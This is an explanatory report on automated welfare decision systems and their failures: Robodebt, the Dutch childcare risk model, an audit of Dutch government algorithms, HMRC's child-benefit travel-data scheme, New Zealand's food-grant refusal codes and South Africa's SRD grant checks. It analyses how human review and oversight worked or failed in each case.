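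Holmes did not find it credible that anyone closely involved could have thought averaging had been dropped, since the number of reviews was the same and the savings were almost the same. In her view, a lawful version would have required Parliament to change, years afterwards, the basis on which people had received their benefits, and she thought both MPs and the public would have resisted this.

She referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose report *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers who were preparing the Cabinet submission. Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, including Morrison and Kathryn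 Campbell, who had headed Human Services. It referred nobody to prosecutors, because the admissible evidence was insufficient and the law bars the use of key admissions in a criminal trial.

Robodebt's calculation, dividing a number by 26, was easy to follow, whereas senior staff in Arkansas testified that they didn't understand the algorithm used there. Several people knew what was wrong with Robodebt, and some had the authority to stop it or at least tell Cabinet.

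### Why the warnings did not stop it

Robodebt had covered about 1,000 people before it expanded in September 2016 to 20,000 letters a week. By Christmas the press was reporting many debts that were demonstrably wrong, and one report described a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service wrote to the minister explaining the fault in averaging. Ministers responded by attacking critics in the media and insisting that the system had not changed.

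The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began his own inquiry. Social Services gave his office a new legal opinion, which cited no statute or case and accepted averaging "as a last resort" when a recipient had been given a chance to provide income details but had not. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion but claimed that Human Services had since met its concerns by letting recipients correct the data, although the plan had included that opportunity from the start.

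The last-resort argument has some merit, but the department already had the option of asking the employer. An agency does have to act on an unexplained discrepancy when it gets no reply, and if silence always ended the matter, people who had been overpaid would learn not to answer. Still, a missing reply is not evidence of how much Daniel earned in a particular fortnight, especially when the letter went to his old address.

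The Ombudsman, who had been misled, reported in April 2017 that the system had many technical faults but that its rules accurately reflected the law. For the next two years, ministers cited his report whenever anyone questioned the scheme, which made it harder for critics to be heard.

Recipients could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, if they could work out how the department had calculated the debt. Some tribunal members overturned debts, ruling that averaging alone could not prove what a person had earned. Human Services followed each ruling in that case but kept averaging other recipients' income. It should have referred these decisions to Social Services to consider an appeal, but an appeal might have settled the legal question against Human Services. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, which made them easier to ignore.

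In 2018 the Department of Social Services finally asked outside lawyers, Clayton Utz, for advice. They advised in a draft that the law did not allow averaging of this kind. The department did not have the advice finalised or act on it.

Two people then took the government to the Federal Court. In the first case, Masterton, government lawyers warned Human Services in March 2019 that its position had no statutory basis. The department recalculated the debt to zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling, but it also agreed to consult the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers. He advised in September that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person's pay was steady and covered exactly the period the employer had reported. On 19 November 2019, almost five years after its own lawyers first raised the problem, the government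 announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged data alone. It also conceded the second case, Amato.

### Repayment and reform

In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and write off A$1.751 billion in debts. Ministers had expected the whole package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years. A class action settled that November for a further A$112 million, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million to end an appeal over the case.

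The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made two recommendations specifically about automated decisions. In Recommendation 17.1, it asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. Agencies would have to offer a clear path to review, explain on their websites in plain language how the automation works, and release their business rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine. In Recommendation 17.2, it asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to audit automated systems for technical faults and for fairness, bias and ease of use.

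Other recommendations deal more directly with what went wrong. Proposals to Cabinet should state whether they need new legislation and include any legal advice on that question. The tribunal's successor should publish first-level social security decisions that raise significant legal points. Officials should have a statutory duty to help the Ombudsman. These measures might well have done more to stop Robodebt than an algorithm audit, because the problem could be seen without examining the code.

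The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle, but recommendations 17.1 and 17.2 committed it only to "consider" acting. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported the response in the same terms. The Attorney-General's Department later issued a consultation paper, *Use of automated decision-making by government*, but there was still no framework in April 2026. In *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* (2026), independent MP Kate Chaney complained that "nothing has changed" and named aged care among the services where staff have little power to override a computer.

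This verdict is too harsh on the reforms as a whole. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says that the government has implemented the recommendations on budget proposals and on dealing with the Ombudsman. A new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024. From 10 December 2026, a separate amendment to the Privacy Act requires agencies to disclose in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions they make by computer, but this disclosure does not let outsiders inspect the programs' rules.

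### Cancelled payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework

The government missed a chance to apply the lessons of Robodebt in the penalty system for job seekers. Software went on cancelling payments automatically after a 2022 Act gave officials discretion over whether to cancel them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded in August 2025 that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) and Services Australia had acted contrary to law. The Act also required DEWR's secretary to establish a Digital Protections Framework, but three years later none existed.

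DEWR was also slow to admit the problem. It paused the cancellations in July 2024 but did not brief the Ombudsman's office about them until late November. People whose payments it had cancelled had to reapply and faced a four-week wait before they could be paid again. InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* reports that the Ombudsman thought DEWR had apparently chosen to leave the risk with job seekers rather than bear it itself.

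A second investigation, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), examined efforts to put things right and the oversight of private employment providers, which make many of the earlier decisions about whether people have met their obligations. In its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025), DEWR accepted the recommendations addressed to it. In December 2025 the government set aside money for compensation. DEWR also promised that a person would consider circumstances such as domestic violence and the risk of homelessness before any future cancellation, and said cancellations would remain paused until it could show the process was lawful.

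### What a reviewer would have needed

If an official had checked Daniel's debt before it went out, and her screen had shown undeclared income of A$1,000 a fortnight, she would probably have approved it, because the arithmetic was right and the figure came from the tax office. To spot the mistake, she would have needed to see his pay for each fortnight, or at least a note that the figure was an average. Michigan's investigators seem to have had the same problem, since averaged wages accounted for most of the reversals in the cases they had handled.

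She also needed to know what to do if the employer wouldn't provide the details. Michigan eventually adopted the right rule, which barred any finding without weekly wages. A program can apply that rule as well as a person can, and software that blocked debts based on an annual total would have protected Daniel better than an official who trusted the average. Judging intent is different because an investigator has to hear someone's explanation before deciding whether they lied, and that takes time and a working phone number.

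Australia's old compliance officers had most of what they needed to check a debt, since they could question the recipient, demand records from the employer and close the case if nothing was owed. But at 20,000 files a year, they would have taken about 43 years to review 866,857 files. Human Services could have kept using the data match to choose which files to check first and accepted that it would recover less money. According to Holmes, the files already reviewed had probably yielded most of the money.

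A single test case like Daniel's would have revealed the fault before either system launched. That might have been enough in Michigan, but in Australia the lawyers had already described the problem, so a reviewer who found it again would also have needed the power to stop a measure that ministers were counting on for savings.

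## The Netherlands: risk scores given to reviewers without reasons

The Dutch benefits agency kept the human review that Michigan and Australia had removed. Its risk model selected childcare benefit applications for an official to decide, and never cut or stopped a benefit itself. The scandal over how the agency treated parents still led the government to resign in 2021.

Childcare benefit covers part of the cost of a nursery or childminder, and about 583,000 households receive it. Toeslagen, the agency that pays it, was then part of the tax authority. It pays in advance and checks later, so a parent who makes a mistake on the form can owe many months of benefit. The model was meant to catch mistakes before such debts grew. But the agency was also under political pressure to fight fraud, especially after a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and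 collected benefits in their names.

### How an application got its score

Agency staff built the model in 2013 and ran it monthly from that April until November 2019. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament from the junior finance minister, describes how it worked. Staff started with applications that officials had already checked and found correct or incorrect. They also listed indicators, facts that might be associated with mistakes. For childcare benefit, these included income, debts to the agency, whether the parent had a partner, the number of children, the type of care and the distance from home to the nursery.

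Training the model determined which indicators separated incorrect applications from correct ones, at what value they did so (for example, a distance of more than 10 kilometres), and how much weight each should carry. The result was a scorecard, which the software used each month to give every application awaiting payment a risk score between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2.

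Officials checked the applications with the highest risk scores. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), gives two descriptions of the cut-off from agency staff. Officials received either the 100 highest-scoring applications or all those above 0.8, topped up with the next highest. In practice, the number depended on how many officials were free, so an application that passed without review in a busy month might have been held for review in a quiet one. Officials received about 26,000 childcare applications this way while the model was in use, or about 325 a month.

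One indicator recorded whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and a "no" raised the score. Staff included it partly because of the Bulgarian fraud and partly because, in their experience, applicants without Dutch nationality made more mistakes. The model counted people with both Dutch and another nationality as Dutch, although the agency unlawfully kept records of their second nationality. Most foreigners need a residence permit to be entitled to benefit, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that the agency could have used less intrusive data and that the nationality indicator was unlawful and discriminatory.

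The agency had already dropped the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict mistakes. But another indicator used the age of the applicant's citizen service number. According to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), an internal document described this indicator as a way to determine how long someone had been in the country. Deleting the nationality field would therefore not necessarily have removed nationality's influence on the scores.

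### What the official could and couldn't check

The officials who handled these files knew neither the score nor the reason for it. They compared each application with the legal conditions and asked the parent for documents if something seemed wrong. New applicants got no money during this check, sometimes for months. Parents who already received benefit kept getting the old amount but had to wait for any increase.

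Suppose Elena, a single mother from Spain, sends her two children to a nursery 14 kilometres from home because it is next to her workplace, and the distance pushes her score to the top of the list. An official who knew that the distance had raised her score could look up her employer's address and release the payment the same day. An official who doesn't know has to look for any kind of mistake, so he asks for the contract, the invoices and her bank statements. Each extra document makes it more likely that Elena will fail to send one or that the agency will lose one.

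When the reviewer finds nothing wrong with the parent's claim, he corrects her case but learns nothing about the model. He doesn't know that the distance between her home and the nursery raised her score, so he can't report that distance is a poor sign of error for parents who use a nursery near work. He also couldn't have objected if her nationality had been the deciding factor.

Hiding the risk score from reviewers protects against automation bias, because an official who reads "risk 0.93, not Dutch" may go looking for fraud. But an official who knows that every file was selected because it looked risky already knows much of what the score would reveal. The agency could have told officials which fact to verify while withholding the score and the applicant's nationality. It could also have given the full reasons to a separate team responsible for testing the model.

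A later study by the agency, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), examined 600 childcare files that the model had selected for review. Officials had asked for evidence in 448 of them and received no reply, or an incomplete one, in 221. They sent a reminder in only 71 of those. Some parts of the agency stopped parents' benefit in the same letter as the reminder, although the law required officials to wait until the new deadline had passed. Parents challenged the decision in 67 of the 600 files and won in 46. The researchers chose equal numbers of files with each outcome, so these figures don't give the rates for everyone the model selected, but they don't suggest that officials checked the files carefully.

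### How review outcomes returned to the model

The agency used the reviewed applications as new training examples. This can improve a model if officials record mistakes accurately. If they also record a missing reply as a mistake, the model will be trained to find people who don't reply.

In a hypothetical case, officials check 1,000 applications from each of two groups, and 100 in each group contain a real mistake. Among the parents whose applications are correct, 10% in the first group and 30% in the second don't answer the agency's letter, perhaps because more of the second group have moved or read Dutch poorly. If officials mark silence as an error, they will record 190 incorrect applications in the first group and 370 in the second. The next version of the model will rate the second group as almost twice as risky, and officials will check more of its members.

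The ministry has acknowledged that officials wrongly reduced benefits when parents didn't send documents or the agency failed to register them properly. Some of these cases therefore probably entered the training data as incorrect applications. For the same reason, the share of selected applications that officials cut or stopped, 60 to 70%, is not a reliable measure of the model's accuracy.

The feedback didn't always make matters worse. The nationality indicator lost weight over the years because officials kept approving applications from people without Dutch nationality, which suggests that they were not simply confirming whatever the model sent them. The agency also had officials assess some applications chosen at random. The *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024) recommends random sampling for such systems. Sampling lets an agency see how often people with low scores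 make mistakes, but it can't correct for officials who count silence as a mistake.

Staff regularly evaluated the model's technical performance and how much money it brought in, but they did not look properly at whom it selected until late 2019, when an advisory committee was examining the agency. They found that the 1,000 highest childcare scores included a disproportionate number of people who lived in cities, had no Dutch nationality, had no partner or had a family income below €20,000. This is partly because people on low incomes receive the largest benefits, but the ministry accepted that it could not rule out bias. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analysed all childcare applications from 2014 and 2018. It found that parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely as others to face some form of supervision, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents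 targeted far more often* (2022).

### The model's part in the scandal

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) drew wide attention to the model. Amnesty's press release, *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), described racial profiling in the system's design and said that tens of thousands of parents had been falsely accused of fraud "as a result". But its Dutch question-and-answer sheet, *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), called the model a small but important part of the scandal, which fits the evidence better.

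Much of the harm came from how officials applied the law, in steps that did not require a risk score. Until the end of 2019, they could stop a parent's benefit and claim it back if information was missing or the parent had not paid a small part of her own contribution. Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000, the benefit covers €10,000, and the parent pays the nursery €1,800 of the remaining €2,000. Officials could demand the whole €10,000 back because of the missing €200. During some periods, the agency could label a parent as having acted with intent or gross negligence solely because her debt exceeded a certain amount, and she could then lose the right to a personal repayment plan.

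Separate teams investigated suspected organised fraud, which often involved a childminding agency or another intermediary. In these investigations, known as CAF cases, employees themselves looked up applicants' nationalities, including second nationalities. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens treated this as a separate violation and also found it discriminatory.

In December 2021 the ministry told parliament that officials had not used the model in CAF fraud investigations. Four months later it admitted that a screening team involved in starting those investigations had received the model's risk scores.

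The agency's 2024 study, the best available comparison, compared the 600 childcare files from the model with 600 that officials had checked only because the parents received a large benefit. In each group, the researchers had chosen 100 files because the parents were known victims of the scandal. Among the remaining 500 parents in each group, the state had recognised 146 as victims in the model group and 145 in the comparison group. Officials sent reminders less often in the comparison group. Across childcare and housing benefit, about 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people the model selected were recognised victims, so most of the tens of thousands of parents in Amnesty's account had probably not come to officials' attention through the model.

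Agency employees collected these data, although two outside professors checked the method and the results. The comparison also covered only what happened after selection. A parent whom the model selected partly because she wasn't Dutch suffered discrimination even if the official then treated her like everyone else. A parliamentary committee of inquiry reported in 2024 that the agency had not corrected the model for bias and had violated the right to equal treatment. The committee also found that the agency had confused the risk of a mistake with the risk of fraud.

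People outside the agency had tried to check the model earlier. In 2013 the deputy ombudsman questioned the nationality indicator. After hearing the agency's explanation, he accepted that the rules were not discriminatory by design but warned that they could be in practice. In July 2017 the tax authority assured the data protection authority that it did not select parents by nationality, and the agency's director withdrew that assurance only in April 2019. Investigators could not confirm which indicators the model had used before March 2016, because nobody had documented the earlier training. The agency approved a data protection assessment for the model in March 2021, eight months after it had stopped using the model.

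By December 2024 the agency was piloting a new selection model for housing benefit. The agency promises that a person will assess every application the model selects, as officials did with the old model.

### Nine algorithms under audit

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines the work of central government, had begun to look at algorithms more widely. Its *Understanding algorithms* (2021) introduced a set of basic requirements for algorithms because the government had none. *Algoritmes getoetst*, the full Dutch report on the audit that followed, groups its findings under governance and accountability, model and data, privacy, IT management, and ethics.

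For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit chose algorithms that were in use, had a large effect on people or businesses and carried a high risk of irresponsible use. It also wanted a mix of policy areas and of simple and complex systems. Three of the nine algorithms met all the audit's requirements.

| Public body | What the algorithm did | Result |
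|---|---|---|
| Central Judicial Collection Agency | Matched traffic fines to number plates | Passed |
| Driver testing office | Decided whether people were medically fit to drive | Passed |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Checked the regularity of benefit payments | Passed |
| Police | Predicted where and when incidents were likely | Failed: no check for bias |
| Directorate-General for Migration | Checked whether foreigners were already registered | Failed: responsibilities not agreed with the supplier |
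| National Office for Identity Data | Judged the quality of passport photos | Failed: same problem, and no independent check of the results |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Assessed Covid support for businesses | Failed: weak IT controls |
| Benefits agency | Awarded housing benefit | Failed: weak IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assessed state pension applications | Failed: weak IT controls |

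Six of the nine organisations did not know which employees had access to the algorithm and its data. With such weak controls, someone could have changed a rule or a record without the organisation being able to identify them. The Identity Data office's problem was closer to the one in Arkansas, since it relied on a supplier's software but could not verify that the software assessed photos correctly.

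The auditors had looked for risky algorithms, so these results don't mean that two-thirds of all government algorithms are unsound. The housing-benefit entry concerns the fixed rules that calculate payments, not the risk model, which the agency had already abandoned. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying. It also warned against simply turning algorithms off. The Social Insurance Bank had turned off one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, which left staff with more manual work and fewer warnings of possible misuse.

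A wider count in October 2024 found 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested. DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that about half had not had a proper risk assessment. Indirect indicators also remained a problem. DutchNews.nl (2026) reports that researchers warned the justice ministry in 2020 that Oxrec, a risk algorithm for offenders, could lead to ethnic profiling because it used postcodes. Officials responded that there had been enough scientific evidence to treat neighbourhood and income as relevant.

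### The register and the caseworker's final say

The Dutch government also runs a public algorithm register, meant to help citizens, journalists and supervisors find out what software public bodies use. Only 5% of the 433 systems were in it when the auditors counted. Some cities keep their own registers, and an entry in one shows how much a reader can learn about human review.

The entry describes Avola, a fixed-rule system that helps caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare. A vendor built it, and legal experts check the coded rules. According to the register, Avola makes no decisions automatically and the caseworker has the final say. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) asked municipal staff, ombudsman employees and civil society groups in a city they call De Gemeente to map how the system and its safeguards fit together.

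One participant pointed out that the register can't show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They may be short of time, and quality-assurance staff check whether departures from Avola's recommendation are justified. These checks make sense because caseworkers can be wrong too, but if caseworkers have to defend only their disagreements, those in a hurry have a reason to agree with Avola. They may also trust Avola because it "implements the law", even when the address or income it received is out of date.

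According to the register, the city has assessed data protection and fundamental rights, but the register does not include the findings. The researchers obtained the fundamental rights assessment and saw no evidence of rights violations, but the city did not track Avola's errors. When asked how it measured them, the city had answered that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to" them. Without counting errors, the city could not know whether they were marginal or how many its caseworkers caught.

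The study doesn't show that caseworkers defer to Avola. It had eight participants, none of them a caseworker or a developer, and its accounts of people wrongly losing benefits are hypothetical. The register's claim may well be true of caseworkers' formal powers, but the officials who reviewed childcare benefit also formally had the final say. To support a stronger claim, the city would have to publish how often caseworkers depart from Avola's recommendation, how often quality-assurance staff accept their reasons, and how many wrong recommendations neither group catches.

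## Wrong records in Britain, New Zealand and South Africa

A correct rule still gives a wrong answer when it is applied to a wrong record. British officials stopped child benefit because they had no record that claimants had returned home. New Zealand officials refused food grants under a code meant for other payments. South African software counted bank deposits as income, whatever they were for. A missing record does harm when an agency assumes that an unrecorded event did not happen. A miscoded record can be harder to spot because the file looks complete.

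### How a missing flight became emigration

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents generally have to live in the UK to get it, but after accepting a claim for a newborn, HMRC may have no further contact with the family until the child turns 16. Parents who move abroad without reporting it can therefore keep receiving the benefit for years. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, describes how HMRC tried to find these parents using travel records from the Home Office, the interior ministry.

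Most of these records come from details that airlines send before a flight. They show who was due to travel, so they include passengers who missed the plane. The UK does not collect border-control data on people leaving, and HMRC's scheme at first covered only flights, not ferries or trains. The Home Office gave HMRC the names of claimants who appeared to have been away for at least 12 weeks.

Suppose Aoife, who lives in Belfast, flies from there to Málaga for a week. She flies back to Dublin because it is cheaper, then takes a bus across the border. The Home Office has a record of her flight out but none of her return. Twelve weeks later, the matching program lists her as absent, and HMRC treats that as a sign that she has emigrated. The records would look the same for a family that flew out and came home by ferry, or for one that never left. GB News' *HMRC warning* describes a mother who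 lost her payments after her child had a seizure at the departure gate, and a childminder who lost hers although she had no passport. The childminder's records presumably included someone else's journey.

The Home Office had warned HMRC that the data alone could not establish where someone lived. HMRC therefore added a check when it piloted the scheme in 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. Experienced staff looked up each match in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers report wages and deduct tax, and dropped anyone who evidently still had a UK job. This removed 527 of 4,183 matches. HMRC suspended payments to the other 3,656 families and found 61% of them ineligible, compared with 50% in its other child-benefit enquiries.

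Even with the check, HMRC had suspended payments to 1,411 families who were entitled to them. The results seem to have been worst in Northern Ireland, although the sources for this are weak. *HMRC Reviews Suspension Of 23,500 Child Benefit Claims*, a post on Pie's commercial tax blog, reports that only 28 of the 129 families flagged in Northern Ireland had left, an error rate of 78%. GB News' *'We're very sorry'* gives a rate of 72%.

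### Who dropped the employment check

HMRC began the full scheme in August 2025 without the PAYE check at the start, as operations staff, analysts and policy staff had agreed at a workshop in May. In *Child Benefit* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, the Treasury minister Dan Tomlinson said the decision was meant to streamline the process. The National Audit Office attributes it more specifically to staffing. HMRC had planned to use staff with compliance experience, but they weren't available in time, so it used temporary staff. Reading PAYE records takes judgment, since a company director or someone with a foreign employer may be on a British payroll while living abroad. HMRC thought this too complicated for the temporary staff and moved the check to the end of the enquiry, by which time the family had lost its payments.

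No senior official was in charge of the whole scheme, and nobody formally assessed the risks of the change. HMRC didn't tell the cross-government board that approved the data sharing about it, because HMRC regarded its internal procedures as outside the board's remit. The Home Office also accidentally searched five years of travel instead of the 12 months used in the pilot, and HMRC noticed only after the scheme had started. The longer search period made parents more likely to face an enquiry about an absence that had ended before their child was born.

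HMRC told the auditors that staff had suspended the payments manually, so it had not used automated decision-making, a distinction that matters in British law. But the procedure was to suspend payments first and ask questions afterwards, and a temporary worker who doubted that Aoife had emigrated had no employment record in front of her to check.

### What parents had to prove

HMRC gave parents a month to show that they lived in the UK. It asked for return tickets, bank statements, and letters from the child's school and a doctor, and it ended the benefit if they didn't reply. Anyone who appeared to have travelled to a country in the European Economic Area, probably the majority, received an untested 14-page letter with 73 questions. Families that had cancelled their holiday had no return ticket to show. One father, who worked at a supermarket, told The Detail that his PAYE records, which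 HMRC already held, would confirm he was in the country (*HMRC 'urgently reviewing' flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*).

HMRC put the burden on parents because most of the people it suspended in the pilot were ineligible, and it thought a small amount of paperwork for a few families was better than asking everyone to reconfirm their claims. That is a fair argument for writing to people flagged by the travel data, but it doesn't justify stopping a father's money before he can answer, or asking him to prove what HMRC could look up.

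By mid-October, a rise in calls from parents had alerted HMRC to the problem. It stopped opening enquiries at the end of the month, apologised, and trained the new staff to do a simpler PAYE check. By mid-November, HMRC had used that check to restore 5,327 payments.

### The latest British figures

PublicTechnology (2026) reported in January that HMRC had resumed payments to 17,048 of the 23,794 families by the end of December. HMRC later corrected its data after further quality checks, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), so this figure is not a reliable count of the families whose benefit HMRC had wrongly stopped. In September 2026 HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), sent Parliament's Treasury Committee a table with rounded figures up to 27 July, which shows only 12,800 families confirmed as eligible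 by December.

| Month | Confirmed eligible | Ineligible | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2,500 | 600 | 20,800 |
| December 2025 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 |
| July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 |

On these figures, about 60% of the families were entitled to the money. In Northern Ireland it was 744 out of 826, or 90%.

Both totals are uncertain. After October, HMRC let parents confirm by phone that they were eligible, without documents, so some of the 14,400 may really have moved abroad. HMRC also ended the benefit of people who didn't reply, so the 9,300 could include parents who gave up on the form. The table doesn't separate these parents from those HMRC found to be living abroad.

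Marks accepted that HMRC had made errors and promised to carry out all the auditors' recommendations. He pointed out that the exercise had protected about £60 million; HMRC had originally expected £128 million in the first year. By April 2026 HMRC had paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200 in compensation.

HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026. It now checks PAYE first, uses ferry and rail records, leaves out Northern Ireland residents who travel to Ireland, and gives parents at least a month to reply before it suspends their benefit. Of the first 650 or so cases to close, almost half were ineligible. That share could rise, because in the first round HMRC cleared most of the eligible families before it reached a decision on the others. The travel data clearly still flag many people who haven't moved, but those people now keep their benefit while they reply.

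### A refusal code that did not apply to food

New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development pays Special Needs Grants to people with urgent costs they can't otherwise meet, most often for food. Staff who refuse an application record the reason by choosing a code. Using documents obtained under the Official Information Act, 1News reported in *MSD told thousands food was 'not an essential need'* (2026) that staff had refused more than 8,000 food-grant applications over six years under the code "not an essential need".

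Graham Allpress, a senior manager at the ministry, replied that some codes apply only to other payments and that staff had selected the wrong one. He said this was an administrative error and did not mean the refusal itself was incorrect. He added that the error affected 0.094% of more than 8.5 million applications.

That percentage understates how common the error was, because it includes approved applications, which need no refusal code. The ministry says it approves 94 to 96% of food-grant applications each year. If all 8.5 million applications were for food, staff refused between 340,000 and 510,000 of them, and about 2% of those refusals had the wrong code.

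Allpress may well be right that many of the refusals were sound, but the code can't show which ones. Suppose an official refuses three people. The first has enough money in the bank. The second, in the official's opinion, caused her own shortage. The third qualifies, but the official has misread her balance. To check these decisions, an auditor would need a bank statement for the first, an account of what the second had spent, and the correct balance for the third. If all three files carry the code "not an essential need", the auditor can't tell the refusals apart or know what evidence to look for.

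PMN News' *Minister must apologise over 8000 food grant blunder* described the applications as "wrongly declined", which the codes don't establish either. The wrong codes also distort the ministry's statistics, because the 8,000 refusals aren't counted under the reasons staff really had. The most common recorded reason in 2025 was that the applicant could reasonably have foreseen the circumstances. It accounted for more than 18,000 refusals, and nobody can tell from the codes how much higher the true figure is.

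An applicant whose case is given the wrong code gets a letter with the wrong explanation. Newshub's *Ministry of Social Development clarifies food is 'essential'* (2021) describes a woman who asked for a $20 food grant after a vet bill had taken all her money. An official told her by phone that she had spent her last two grants on vet bills instead of food, but the letter confirming the refusal gave the reason as "not an essential need". If she had appealed based on the letter, she would have argued that food is essential, which nobody disputed, and left the real objection unanswered.

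Case notes or the applicants might still reveal why staff refused some of these grants. The ministry could check a random sample of the 8,000 to find out how many refusals were justified. It could also have two officials code the same refusals separately, to see whether its other codes are more reliable. Allpress's published comments do not mention any such review.

### Bank deposits counted as income

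South Africa created the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults with no means of support during the pandemic. It now pays R370 a month to about 8.5 million people, and the income limit is R624 a month. Judge Leonard Twala (2025) described in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* how the state checks applicants against the records of the home affairs department, the unemployment insurance fund, the student aid scheme and the tax service. The social security agency, SASSA, also checks their bank accounts every month. Under regulations from April 2022, the bank check overrode a database if the two conflicted.

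A bank record shows that money arrived, but often not why. Suppose Thandi has no income, and her brother sends her R700 to buy their mother's medicine. The bank's record is accurate, but the software counts the deposit as income. That puts her R76 over the limit, and she loses that month's grant. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) gives temporary loans and money received on behalf of someone else as examples of deposits mistaken for income. The two organisations that brought the case also argued that the check recorded income when none had arrived and counted money twice when it moved between members of a household.

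Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, when the new regulations took effect. Applications fell almost as steeply, from 15.8 million to 8.1 million, so the share approved stayed at about 69%. The fall in approvals therefore seems to reflect fewer applications more than rejections by the checks, and it can't be used to estimate the checks' error rate. The Wits article attributes the fall to the digital application process, but the government had also cut the income limit from R595 to R350 and ended applications on paper or in person.

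Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, reports that in court the organisations cited their own estimate of the database error rate, 33%, and said that 99% of appeals failed. That failure rate shows very little about whether the first decisions were right, because the rules barred applicants from adding new evidence. Thandi could not submit her brother's message about the medicine, so her appeal would be decided on the same deposit. The state conceded before Twala that the appeal process was too narrow.

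In January 2025 Twala declared the regulations authorising the bank and database checks unconstitutional. He held that once-off payments and gifts should not count as income. He ordered the government to accept applications in person, raise the income limit and progressively increase the grant. According to the law firm Fasken (2025), he also required appeals to allow new evidence.

The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that Herman van Eeden, representing the social development department and SASSA, admitted that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people but said those people could appeal and have the information corrected. Unless practice has changed, this is hard to reconcile with the state's earlier concession. He also argued that replacing automated checks with human ones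 for about 15 million people would cause "administrative paralysis".

He is probably right about checking everyone by hand every month. But SASSA could keep the automated check and have a person look only at the deposits that applicants dispute. The Treasury's estimate that the ruling could cost R93 billion to R139 billion is not an objection to this, because it depends on how far the grant and the income limit rise. Jason Brickhill, for the two organisations, argued that if the government wants fewer recipients, it should openly change who qualifies instead of relying on databases that exclude people.

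The judges reserved their decision. The department later told Parliament that it could not finalise its plans for a permanent basic income until the court ruled, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. The government has extended the grant until March 2028.

### Who could have noticed first

HMRC could have caught many of its errors before stopping any payments, since PAYE already showed which parents were working in the UK. It could also have caught them in the first seven weeks, when it opened only about 2,000 enquiries. If it had checked those against PAYE before expanding in mid-September, it would probably have found that around a fifth of the parents had jobs in the UK, the proportion the check later removed from the whole group. Instead, it tracked savings and the number of ineligible claims. Complaints about child benefit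 in general didn't rise, so they didn't alert HMRC to the errors.

In New Zealand, the official who chose the code was the first person who could have seen that it made no sense for food. A person made the mistake, so more human review of software would not have helped. A designer could have prevented it by leaving "not an essential need" off the list for food grants. The ministry had known since at least April 2021 that one applicant had received such a letter. The Ministry of Social Development (2024) answered an information request with a table of refused food grants by quarter and reason, so its staff were already counting the codes. The Spinoff's *Ministry apologises after beneficiary told food 'not an essential need'* (2026) reported that in January 2026 the ministry apologised to another applicant and again blamed a staff member for selecting the wrong code.

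The people who wrote South Africa's regulations could have foreseen that bank deposits would include loans and gifts. But only Thandi and her brother knew what this R700 was for, and an official with full access to her account might have made the same mistake as the software. So it was reasonable to expect her to explain the deposit, as long as someone would consider her explanation. HMRC had much less reason to ask parents for proof, because it could have checked many of their jobs itself.

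## Australian aged care: assessors who may not change the result

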